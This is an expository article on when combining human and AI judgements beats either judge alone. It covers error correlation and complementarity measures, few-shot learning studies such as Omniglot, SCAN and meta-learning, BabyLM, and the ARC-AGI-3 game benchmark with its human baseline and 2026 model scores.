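# Why people and AI models make different mistakes, and when combining their judgements helps

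## How people and AI models learn, and what it means for judgements to be complementary

Human–AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI model judging the same cases can be right more often together than either would be alone. If a radiologist and an image-reading program miss different tumours, a good way of combining their readings would find more than the better reader finds alone. Hospitals, banks and courts already use people and models together in roughly this way, usually hoping for such a gain. The results so far are poor. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 studies. On average, the combination did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23 standard deviations), and it beat both in only about 30% of cases.

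People and AI models learn differently, which is the reason to expect a gain from combining their judgements. People learn many tasks from a few trials and reason about new situations with ideas they already have. Machine-learning systems extract statistical relationships from very large sets of examples, and mostly stop learning when training ends. The argument is that judges who learn so differently will get different items wrong, so a joint decision can correct some of the errors. This is plausible, but it can fail in several ways. For example, a blurred photograph may be hard for both people and models, however they learned to see. Two judges may also get quite different items wrong without anyone being able to tell which judge to believe on a given item.

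### Training and use

The AI models behind today's chatbots are networks of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the model's output for a given input. Developers collect training data, which for a leading model includes an immense number of texts, images and recordings. An algorithm, rather than a person, then adjusts the weights when the model's output differs from the target. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, before people use the model, developers refine it with smaller, chosen datasets and rewards for good outputs.

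Using a model doesn't ordinarily change its weights. If a doctor corrects a model's reading of a scan, the network that reads the next scan is still the same, unless the developers gather such corrections and train the model further. Developers do train models further from time to time, and they also connect them to databases of recent facts.

A model can still adapt within a single use, without any change to its weights. If the input includes three worked examples of an unfamiliar task, the model can often complete a fourth. This adaptation to the current input is called in-context learning, and it doesn't persist once the input is gone.

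Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, survey engineers' attempts to make such gains last. Older research assumed that a model learns before its release and stores what it learns in its weights. Some of the newer systems in the survey keep memories across sessions or store working procedures as reusable skills, and others keep adjusting their weights during use. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November 2026 paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, whose language model changes its own weights. The researchers tested it by giving it a broken version of itself and having it repair the error, which is a much narrower task than learning a trade over twenty years. Developers still usually keep models fixed after training, although models can now change after it.

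### Different information and different processing

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace differing errors to two sources. They treat a judgement as information that is processed into a decision, so two judges who decide the same case differently must differ in the information available to them (information asymmetry) or in how they process the same information (capability asymmetry).

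A radiologist who has talked to the patient knows things that the X-ray does not show, and a driving assistant with laser sensors has measurements that the driver lacks. These are information asymmetries, and in principle they are easy to remedy by sharing the information. For example, someone can type the patient's history into the model's input. A capability asymmetry remains even after the information is shared. If the radiologist and the model have the same image and the same notes, any remaining difference in their errors comes from how they process them.

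The line between information and capability is not always clear. A model trained on a million X-rays could be said to have either more information than the doctor or more capability. Hemmer and colleagues count past experience as capability, while Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity*, count it as input. The first classification is more convenient for comparing judges on a given case, because "information" then refers only to what each judge has on that case, and everything learned earlier is treated as part of the judge.

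Hemmer and colleagues describe several differences in capability between people and AI models. People have greater sample efficiency, meaning they need fewer examples or trials to reach a given level of performance. They can manage a decision task after a few trials, while AI models need vast amounts of training data. An AI model encodes relationships inferred from that data, whereas people have compositional mental models, which are inner representations of how things work, built from parts that can be recombined for a new situation. Someone who knows what a magnet and a lock do can guess how a magnetic lock behaves without having seen one. A system that has only learned which features of a picture go with the label "cow" may rely on the grass around the animal. People also gather experience over a lifetime, but a model's experience is limited to the cases in its training, apart from occasional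 updates.

AI models, for their part, can work through more material than any person could read, do it much faster, and respond to small variations in the data. Rastogi and colleagues observe that people are worse than machine-learning systems at perceiving small differences between numerical values.

Hemmer and colleagues support the contrasts that favour people largely with work published between 2011 and 2022, and the AI they have in mind is typically a model trained for one task on labelled cases of that task. These contrasts may apply less well to a general-purpose model of 2026, which learns differently. It goes through an enormous amount of data once, and may then need only a handful of examples of a new task in its input. This makes "few trials against large training sets" hard to state fairly. The model may need no more examples of the new task than a person does. Its total is huge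 if we also count its earlier training, but a person also brings decades of seeing and handling things to the first trial.

These contrasts are best treated as hypotheses, which experiments can test by showing people and models the same unfamiliar character once, giving them the same game without instructions, or showing them the same distorted photograph. If the contrasts hold, people and models should have recognisably different error profiles, meaning which items they get wrong and what wrong answers they give. People should make mistakes on fine distinctions and when there is a lot of material to judge, while models should make mistakes on cases that are rare or that combine familiar things in ways the training data did not.

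Rastogi and colleagues drew their list of human and machine strengths from several earlier ones, including a 2017 review by Lake and colleagues of what people could do and machines then could not, and a 2019 comparison by Shrestha and colleagues for decisions in organisations. Rastogi and colleagues sort the differences into four groups: how each judge defines the task, the inputs each uses, how each processes them, and the outputs each produces. Outputs include speed, the ability to explain a decision, and the actions open to each judge. For example, a call screener in child protection can phone someone to learn more, while a model can only recommend for or against an investigation.

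The input-processing-output picture leaves out differences in how the task is defined. Rastogi and colleagues cite a tool that hospitals used to find patients in need of care. It predicted what a patient would cost, which was a poor stand-in for need and gave worse results for black patients than for white ones. A doctor assessing need is doing a different task from such a tool, and so may overrule it without having better information or a better way of processing it. All the measures of complementarity below assume one question with one correct answer.

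Such lists also go out of date. Rastogi and colleagues count consistency as a machine strength, since a standard algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often do not, which is why Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, can ask a model the same question five times and use the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. In a newer list, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, credit people with contextual understanding and ethical judgement, and AI with speed, scale and pattern recognition. They describe the evidence for complementarity as mixed and highly dependent on context. Even a correct list is of limited use for joint decisions, which have to be right in individual cases, because it only describes tendencies across many cases.

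### What a joint decision could gain

To measure any of this, Hemmer and colleagues give each decision a loss, a number that is zero for a perfect answer and larger the further the answer is from the truth. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the loss is 0 or 1 and the average loss is the error rate. Let $L_H$ be the average loss of the human alone, $L_{AI}$ that of the AI alone, and $L_I$ that of their integrated decision. The pair reaches complementary team performance, a standard that Hemmer and colleagues take over from earlier work on AI explanations such as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), when

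$$L_I < \min(L_H, L_{AI}).$$

The inequality is strict, so the team must do better than the better of its two members does alone. If a person's accuracy rises from 70% to 85% with help from a model that is 90% accurate, the team still fails the test, because the model alone would have done better. According to Hemmer and colleagues, this is the usual outcome in experiments, where AI help improves people's performance but the team still does worse than the AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that two very poor judges pass if they are even slightly less poor together. The test also doesn't measure how large the gain was or how much extra time and attention it took.

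Complementarity potential is the most that a joint decision could remove, namely the whole error of the better judge:

$$CP = \min(L_H, L_{AI}).$$

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate complementarity potential with an invented set of 25 items. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. So only the AI errs on 8 items, only the human errs on 10, and both are right on the remaining 2. The AI is the better judge, so the potential for improvement is its 13 errors. Someone who always picked the right answer when either judge had it would correct 8 of these and get 20 items right. The other 5 can't be corrected this way because neither judge has the right answer. The 10 items that only the human gets wrong add no improvement, since the AI already has them right.

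This splits the potential into two parts. When the AI is the better judge overall, they are

$$CP_{inh} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\; l_{AI}^{(i)} - l_H^{(i)}\right), \qquad CP_{coll} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(l_H^{(i)},\; l_{AI}^{(i)}\right),$$

where $l_H^{(i)}$ and $l_{AI}^{(i)}$ are the two losses on item $i$ and $N$ is the number of items. If the human is the better judge, the two losses change places in the left-hand formula. Inherent potential, on the left, adds up what the weaker judge could contribute on the items where it happens to do better. Collaborative potential, on the right, adds up the error that remains even after taking the better answer every time. On any single item the two terms sum to the AI's loss, so over all items they sum to $L_{AI}$, which is the whole potential. In the example they come to 8/25 and 5/25, and together to 13/25.

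Collaborative potential requires an answer that neither judge gave. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a program that finds no cancer. Once the radiologist sees which regions of the scan led to the program's result and compares them with the patient's history, the two may arrive at the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour. For questions with a fixed set of answers, correcting the 5 items would take some interaction of this sort. For numerical estimates, a formula can sometimes produce the new answer. Suppose a person guesses that a house will sell for 280,000, a model guesses 330,000, and it sells for 300,000. The average of the guesses, 305,000, is closer than either because they missed in opposite directions.

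Real teams also introduce new errors. Hemmer and colleagues extend their example with a made-up collaboration that corrects 3 of the 8 errors that the human could correct and 3 of the 5 that neither judge could, but gets 2 items wrong that the AI alone had right. The team ends with 9 errors instead of 13, a reduction of 4 out of a possible 13, or 31% of the potential.

Oracle accuracy is a simpler measure for cases where the joint decision has to be one of the two answers already given. It is the share of items that at least one judge gets right. No method that only picks between the two answers can exceed it, and a method can reach it only by knowing which judge is right whenever they differ. The two judges' accuracies alone do not determine it. For example, a model that is right on 70 of 100 items could be paired with either Ann or Ben, who are each also right on 70.

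| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ann right | 65 | 5 |
| Ann wrong | 5 | 25 |
| Ben right | 45 | 25 |
| Ben wrong | 25 | 5 |

Ann and the model have an oracle accuracy of 75%, meaning that at least one of them is right on 75% of items. For Ben and the model, it is 95%. You couldn't tell this difference from their individual scores. If errors were independent, a person and a model with 30% error each would both be wrong on about 9 items in 100. Ann and the model are both wrong on 25, and Ben and the model on 5. Error correlation is the tendency of two judges to err on the same items more often than they would by chance.

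The same check shows that the 25-item example is generous. With 13 and 15 errors among 25 items, chance alone would make both wrong on about 8 items, but in the example both are wrong on only 5. Real pairs tend to look more like Ann. Shi and colleagues collected judgements on 3,957 items connected with AI safety. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. The committee was right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so the oracle accuracy was 78.0%. Both were therefore wrong on 22%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. People and the model shared many of their errors, but there was still a good deal to gain from combining their judgements.

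Shi and colleagues also give a limit on that gain. They call the share of items where the human is right and the AI wrong the opportunity, and the share where the AI is right and the human wrong the risk. Picking between the two answers can add at most the smaller of these shares to the better judge's accuracy, which is 12.7 points in their data. For right-or-wrong questions, this limit is the same as what Hemmer and colleagues call inherent potential. It shrinks as the better judge improves. If a model is right on 98% of items, for example, picking can add at most two points.

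### Knowing whom to trust

Potential becomes a gain only if a person or a rule can select the right answer. Routing uses a rule to decide, item by item, whether to take the human's answer or the AI's, and in practice it has recovered little of the potential gain. The routing rules that Shi and colleagues tried added almost nothing on average to the better single judge's score, out of a possible 12.7 points. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the AI alone scored 68.9% and routing reached 69.3%, against a ceiling of 77.8%.

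In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn two judges' stated probabilities into one answer to a yes-or-no question. They prove that, unless such a rule in effect always follows the same judge, there are situations in which it does worse than the less accurate judge. This applies, for example, to the obvious rule of following whichever judge is more confident. The result holds even when both judges are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, exactly 70% of the cases to which a judge gives a 70% chance turn out positive.

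An invented example shows how following the more confident of two calibrated judges can lower accuracy. A doctor and a program each state the chance that a scan shows a fracture, and both only ever say 80% or 30%. There are 20 scans. On 8 of them both say 80%, and all 8 show a fracture. On another 8 both say 30%, and 3 of those show a fracture. On the remaining 4 they disagree, with each saying 80% twice and 30% twice, and none of the 4 shows a fracture. Both judges are calibrated, since 8 of the 10 scans that each rates at 80% show a fracture, as do 3 of the 10 that each rates at 30%. If 80% counts as predicting a fracture and 30% as predicting none, each judge alone gets 15 scans right. Following the more confident judge means choosing 80% whenever they disagree, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. That gets all 4 disagreements wrong and lowers the score to 13. Following the less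 confident judge would have given 17, which is the oracle accuracy.

We know how often the doctor and the program are each right when they give an answer "80%", but we don't know how their errors are related, including how often each is right when the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods of combining judges deal with this problem in one of two ways. Some require the judges to err independently, which we can't assume of a person and a model. Others use a record of past cases, with both judges' answers and the correct ones, to learn when to follow each judge.

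Ferrario and colleagues stress that complementary team performance can be measured only after the fact, because it requires the correct answers, which a person deciding a case today does not have. A good record from last year is evidence about the pairing, but since then the model may have been updated, people may have changed how they use it, and the cases may have shifted. The theorem leaves only one arrangement that needs no such record, in which one judge decides every case unless a second judge is certain of the answer. If both judges are calibrated, this can never do harm, but it corrects only the errors that are obvious to the second judge.

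## Learning new characters and invented words from a few examples

Characters from foreign alphabets are useful for testing how people and machines learn from few examples, because most adults have never seen them but can easily tell them apart. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems in a dataset called Omniglot, which records the pen strokes as well as the finished images. In their main experiment, people saw one image of a new character and had to find another example of it among 20 different characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

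Forty people had an average error rate of 4.5%. The neural networks of the time did worse, although the researchers had first trained them on characters from 30 other alphabets. A convolutional network, the type that then led in recognising objects in photographs, got 13.5% wrong, and a variant optimised for one-example learning got 8.0% wrong. The researchers' own program, Bayesian program learning (BPL), got 3.3% wrong. They had trained it on the same 30 alphabets, but with the pen strokes as well as the images.

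### How a program builds a character

BPL treats a character as a short program for drawing it. To generate a new character, it first picks the number of strokes and the number of smaller movements in each stroke. A stroke lasts from putting the pen down to lifting it, and brief pauses separate the smaller movements within it. BPL picks each movement from a library, with probabilities that depend on the movement before, and then sets its size and exact shape. Finally, it sets whether each new stroke begins at the start of an earlier one, at its end or somewhere along it, or stands apart.

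Each run of the finished program gives one drawing of the character. BPL varies the strokes slightly each time, as a human hand does, may stretch or tilt the whole drawing, and turns the pen's path into ink. If $\psi$ is the character, $\theta^{(m)}$ the pen movements in its $m$-th drawing and $I^{(m)}$ the resulting image, the probability of a character together with $M$ drawings of it is

$$P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\theta^{(m)} \mid \psi)\, P(I^{(m)} \mid \theta^{(m)}).$$

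BPL estimates these probabilities from the 30 training alphabets. It uses them to learn how many strokes a character usually has, which movements tend to follow each other, and how much two drawings of the same character differ.

To recognise a character, BPL searches for programs that could have produced the example image and keeps the most probable ones. It then adjusts these programs to fit each of the 20 candidates, within the usual range of variation, and picks the candidate with the highest probability given the example.

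One example is enough because BPL has already learned from other characters how much strokes usually vary, which a single drawing can't show. The example only has to show which strokes the new character has and how they connect. Suppose the character is a tall vertical line with a hook halfway down. If another writer tilts the line and widens the hook, much of the ink will be in different places, but small adjustments to one program can produce both drawings. A method that only measured the distance between shapes had an error rate of 38.8%.

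BPL is a concrete example of a compositional mental model. The strokes are parts that it can reuse in other characters, and the relations are ways of putting them together. BPL's error rate rose to 14.0% when the researchers limited it to a single stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they instead removed what it had learned about variation between drawings.

The same program can also draw and invent characters. The researchers asked people and BPL to draw new examples of a character after seeing it once, then asked judges which drawings came from the machine. The judges were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When people and BPL instead invented characters in the style of a given alphabet, the judges were right 49% of the time.

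BPL behaves like people on these tasks, but this doesn't prove that people recognise characters in the same way. Some separate evidence suggests that they do. Older experiments found that the way people learn to write a new character affects how they later perceive it. BPL also misses things people notice, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional bar across a 7.

Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so a model trained on 30 hasซeen far more than most people learn. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, compared results from training on 30 alphabets with results from training on only 5. They included a newer type of network, the prototypical network, which uses meta-learning. It practises on thousands of small learning tasks to get better at learning new ones.

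| Errors on the original task | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets (two selections) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.8% and 29.3% |

But by then another network had reached an error rate of 1.5% on the same type of task, lower than both BPL and the people in the experiment. Its developers had quadrupled the number of characters in its training set by adding rotated copies, and had also distorted the images. The human error rate may also be too high, since the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. So by 2018, networks could already match people at recognising a new character from one example, but only after much more training on other characters.

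### The argument for model building

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016; journal version 2017) make a general argument from such results in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They distinguish two approaches to learning. In pattern recognition, a system finds features that go with a label or reward in a large training set. In model building, a learner forms a model of what causes its observations, which it can use to explain, imagine and plan as well as predict.

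"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" argues that people learn mostly by building models, and that several things make this fast. Infants already expect solid objects to persist and move along smooth paths, and expect other people to have goals, and later learning builds on these expectations. People also construct new ideas from old parts. For example, someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can recognise its wheels, platform and handlebars from scooters and motorcycles, and needs to learn only how this vehicle combines them. People also prefer ideas that reflect how things come about, and use what they learned on one task to learn the next one faster.

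Judgements about towers of wooden blocks show how a model of the way objects behave might help. Lake and colleagues discuss a network called PhysNet, which learned to predict from an image whether a tower would fall. It did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better than people on computer-made images. But it was trained on between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes, and it learned only to predict whether towers of two to four cubes would fall. People can also say what would happen if someone glued two blocks together, made one of lead or bumped the table. If they do this by running a rough simulation of the blocks in their heads, they can change one part and run it again. A system that relies on learned features may need new training for each change.

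In one of the paper's examples, a network that wrote captions for news photographs made the kind of errors we would expect from this argument. It often named the main objects correctly but missed the physical forces, what the people were thinking, or what was causing what. The paper limits its claim to the kinds of concepts that children pick up as word meanings, noting that people are slow to learn school subjects such as logarithms and genetics, and that machines already did better than people with financial and weather data.

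### Commands that networks could not combine

Language allows a stricter test, because a learner should be able to use a new word immediately in familiar kinds of sentences. Someone who learns that "to dax" means a certain movement can follow the instruction "dax twice" without another example. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested whether neural networks could do the same. It introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, with the correct sequence of actions for each command. For example, "jump thrice" means three jumps, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times.

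They tested 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and were then standard in machine translation. The best network got 99.8% right when tested on a random fifth of the commands. Its training had included every part of each new test command, in many similar commands.

The researchers then trained networks on all the commands for walking, running and looking, but included the word "jump" only by itself. "Jump" alone made up about a tenth of the training, to make sure the networks learned the word. The test commands combined it with other words, as in "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% of them right. In another test, the commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, and the best network got 20.8% right.

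The network should represent related words similarly. Its representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but "jump" was not close to any other command. The network had learned what "twice" does to "run" and "walk", but had no basis for treating "jump" as the same kind of word. It could learn to use "jump", but it needed many examples. Training it on 8 combinations with "jump" raised its score on new ones to 38.3%, and training it on 32 raised it to 88.4%.

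Even the successful networks made errors that people would be unlikely to make. When "turn left" was used instead of "jump", scores reached about 90%, because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left". Yet one of these networks carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly and failed on "jump right and turn left". A person working with such a network therefore can't assume that success on hard cases means it will get easy ones right.

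### People and a network learn the same invented language

Lake and Baroni had assumed that people would find such tasks easy. In a later study, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they measured how well people do. Participants saw 14 examples of instructions in an invented language, each with a row of coloured circles as its meaning. They then had to give the meanings of 10 new instructions, with the examples still on the screen.

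In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" meant showing the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" was red, red, red. "Kiki" swapped the items before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, red. Participants had to work out these rules from the examples and then combine them in longer instructions.

The 25 participants in the analysis gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time even when the answer was longer than any they had seen. Many of their errors followed a pattern. In 24.4% of the errors, they gave each word one circle of its own, as if "fep" were another colour. In 23.3% of the errors on instructions with the swapping word, they kept the colours in the order of the words, for example by answering red, blue for "dax kiki lug".

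People seem to have these preferences before they see any examples. Lake and Baroni gave 29 other people seven instructions with no examples and asked for plausible guesses. Of these people, 62% gave each word its own circle, 79% kept to the order of the words, and 93% gave every instruction a different meaning. These preferences help people learn real languages, where different words usually mean different things, but they lead to errors when a language has a word like "kiki".

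The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, using a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They generated 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented rules. For each task, the network received some examples and a new instruction, and training adjusted its weights when its answer differed from the target. Word meanings changed with each task, so the network had to infer them from the examples to succeed. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so this is a case of in-context learning.

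In the most successful training run, the network's top answers were all correct on the task that people had done. When the researchers sampled from its possible answers, 82.4% were correct, close to the human figure. On SCAN's "jump" test, the same method had an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a similar transformer without the meta-learning. So standard neural networks can learn to combine words systematically if their training requires it, despite the failures of 2018.

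The network also made some of the same errors as people, because Lake and Baroni had put human-like errors into its training targets at about the rate people make them. The instructions that people found harder were mostly harder for the network too (a correlation of 0.79 over the 10 instructions). This similarity is useful in a model of human thought, but it makes the network's answers a poor complement to a person's, since the network tends to fail where the person needs help. How similar two judges' errors are depends partly on what their training rewarded, not only on whether one is a person and the other a machine.

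The network still failed completely on the SCAN commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in training, and on new, more complex sentence structures in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network can handle new tasks that resemble those it practised on, but not new kinds of task.

### How much language a learner needs

Language models need far more language than children do. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues that children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year. At 7 million a year, a child has heard about 90 million words by the age of 13. Current language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), and a child hearing words at the same rate would need more than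 140,000 years to hear one trillion.

The yearly BabyLM Challenge tests how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Its two main tracks limit participants to 100 million and 10 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first round, in 2023, scored higher on the competition's tests than Llama 2, a Meta model with vastly more training. This suggests that much of the grammar these tests measure can be learned from far less text than developers normally use. The tests cover mainly grammar and language understanding, so the result doesn't mean that a small model could replace a large one.

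The 2025 round also limited models to about ten passes through their training text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the best entries changed the design of the network or what it was trained to predict. The most popular approach, arranging the training material in a helpful order as a teacher might, was less effective.

Children also get input that a word count leaves out, such as sights and conversation, which could explain the gap. So far, imitating this input has not helped models much. Charpentier and colleagues added a track in which a larger model could correct the learner's sentences, but scores were generally higher in the 100-million-word track without this correction. Models that learned from images as well as text remained difficult to train. The type of speech may not be decisive either, since *BabyBabelLM* (2025)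 cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar.

The 2026 BabyLM round keeps both word limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, according to its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Earlier rounds used only English training text, so it was hard to tell how far their lessons applied to other languages.

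### Is the comparison fair?

People learn new characters quickly partly because they have decades of experience, and some researchers argue that evolution should count as a further, very long period of training. Lake, Ullman and colleagues accept that people start with much more than a network does. They think this supports their argument, because they want to know what people start with and how to give it to machines. They take no position on how much of it is innate, but they doubted that adjusting the weights of a conventional network could ever produce it alone, no matter how much data the network had. The 2023 results weaken this doubt somewhat. A standard transformer acquired one of the abilities they had in mind through changes to its weights alone, but only with training tasks that Lake and Baroni had designed for the purpose.

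When a person and a model make a decision together, whether the model still makes an error matters more than why the person can avoid it. A doctor who recognises a rare condition from one earlier case can correct the model's error whether that skill comes from evolution, medical school or both.

Today's large models often need only a few examples of a new task too, thanks to in-context learning, but they usually need a lot of training to develop this ability. Some of the BabyLM tests require extra training for each task. Charpentier and colleagues looked into giving models the task in the input instead, but concluded that BabyLM's training sets were too small for reliable in-context learning to develop. They cite research by Olsson and colleagues, in which the parts of a network needed for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), many times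 the number of words a child hears.

Such large amounts may not be necessary when a network is trained directly for in-context learning, as in Lake and Baroni's 2023 study. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports another example, a network that practised on many related tasks and could then apply rules from a few examples to new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when different kinds alternated.

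The variety of the training data may also matter. SCAN has only four verbs that work like "jump", including "jump" itself, so a network trained on it sees little evidence that new verbs can be used in the same way. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) tests this by adding up to 90 nonsense verbs to the training commands. As the title indicates, transformers can learn to combine words in new ways when they have seen enough different words of the same type. A large language model has seen many thousands of verbs, so the old SCAN scores are a poor guide to what it can do.

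A recent experiment still found a difference between people and models. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught both the invented verb "blorked" in active sentences only, then tested whether they could use it in the passive, which reverses the order of the nouns. For example, "the snow blorked the tomato" becomes "the tomato was blorked by the snow". People learned by dragging nouns into the gaps in 12 sentences and finding out whether they were right. The researchers trained the models further on versions of the same sentences.

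The nouns determined whether the new verb could have a familiar meaning. In one version, white things blorked red things, which fits no known English verb. People did about as well in the passive as in the active (the data were 16 times more likely if there was no difference), but all the models did worse in the passive. The models also did worse when buildings blorked vehicles, although a few less common verbs, such as "shelter", fit that pattern. According to Wilson and Frank, the models succeeded only when they could treat the new verb like one they already knew, as when people blorked drinks and the verb could mean something like "drink".

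This difference in ability could make people and models err on different items. Both learned from the same sentences, but people could apply a rule about word order to a verb without a plausible meaning, while the models relied on the verb's resemblance to other verbs. However, the models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and all of them learned the verb through changes to their weights. A leading model of 2026 would normally get the 12 sentences in its input instead, and might do better.

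## Working out an unfamiliar game without instructions

In the tasks with characters and invented words, someone else chose the examples. A player facing an unfamiliar game without instructions also has to find the evidence, by trying things and watching what happens.

In the 2010s, researchers often used the Atari game Frostbite to illustrate how slowly machines learned unfamiliar games. The player jumps between drifting ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo, and has to get inside it before the temperature reaches zero. DeepMind trained a network called DQN on the game by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network starts with random moves and adjusts its weights to earn more points. DQN practiced for about 924 hours and a professional games tester for about two, but DQN scored less than a tenth as many points as the tester.

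Lake, Ullman and colleagues discuss this comparison in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People". Later versions of the network nearly matched the tester, but they also needed hundreds of hours, and after the first few hours they played hardly better than random. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and reached the tester's level within 20 minutes of practice. Someone who has learned Frostbite can also play it for a different goal straight away, such as getting the lowest possible score, while a network trained to earn points would need new training.

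As with the characters, people had earlier experience to draw on, since they already knew about ice, water and falling in.

### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new games, tests the same ability in today's general-purpose models. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests for AI, launched it in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo key and the option to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

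*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games whose designers tried to exclude learned knowledge. They used no letters, numbers or pictures of recognisable things such as flowers or keys. The games rely only on basic expectations, such as that objects persist, things bounce or fall, and some things pursue goals. In one game, pressing one key rotates a container and pressing another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen.

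Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones, so the games test compositional mental models. Random moves should beat a level less than once in 10,000 tries, although the foundation allows some lucky wins on the first level.

### The human baseline

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a typical attempt took seven or eight minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed all its levels.

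A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of moves the model made, the level's score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with an upper limit of 115%. Suppose the baseline is 10 moves and a model needs 100. The ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the model earns 1% for completing the level. With 20 moves it would earn 25%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise models that try everything until something works. In official tests it also stops a model after five times the human median, so the model in this example would actually run out of moves at 50 and earn nothing.

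The score for a game is an average in which later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the last contributes 5/15 and the first 1/15. A model that completes the first level as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores 6.7% for that game. The total score is the average over all the games and can't exceed 100%.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of moves on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the lowest number of moves. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player. It also raised the limit for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer bring an otherwise excellent player's score below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

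The foundation also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. This is true partly because the foundation dropped or revised the games that fewer than two people completed. Solving 100% of the games is different from scoring 100%, because the score also depends on the number of moves. A model that completed every level of every game in twice the baseline number of moves would have solved 100% of the games but scored 25%.

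Individual people completed the 25 public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, according to a sum of ARC Prize's figures. All 10 people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% by the measure used for models. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but this one is plausible given how many attempts failed. The baseline is also higher than a typical person's performance because it uses only the people who completed the level.

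### From below 1% to 100%

Models at first scored far below even 48%. The best score in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

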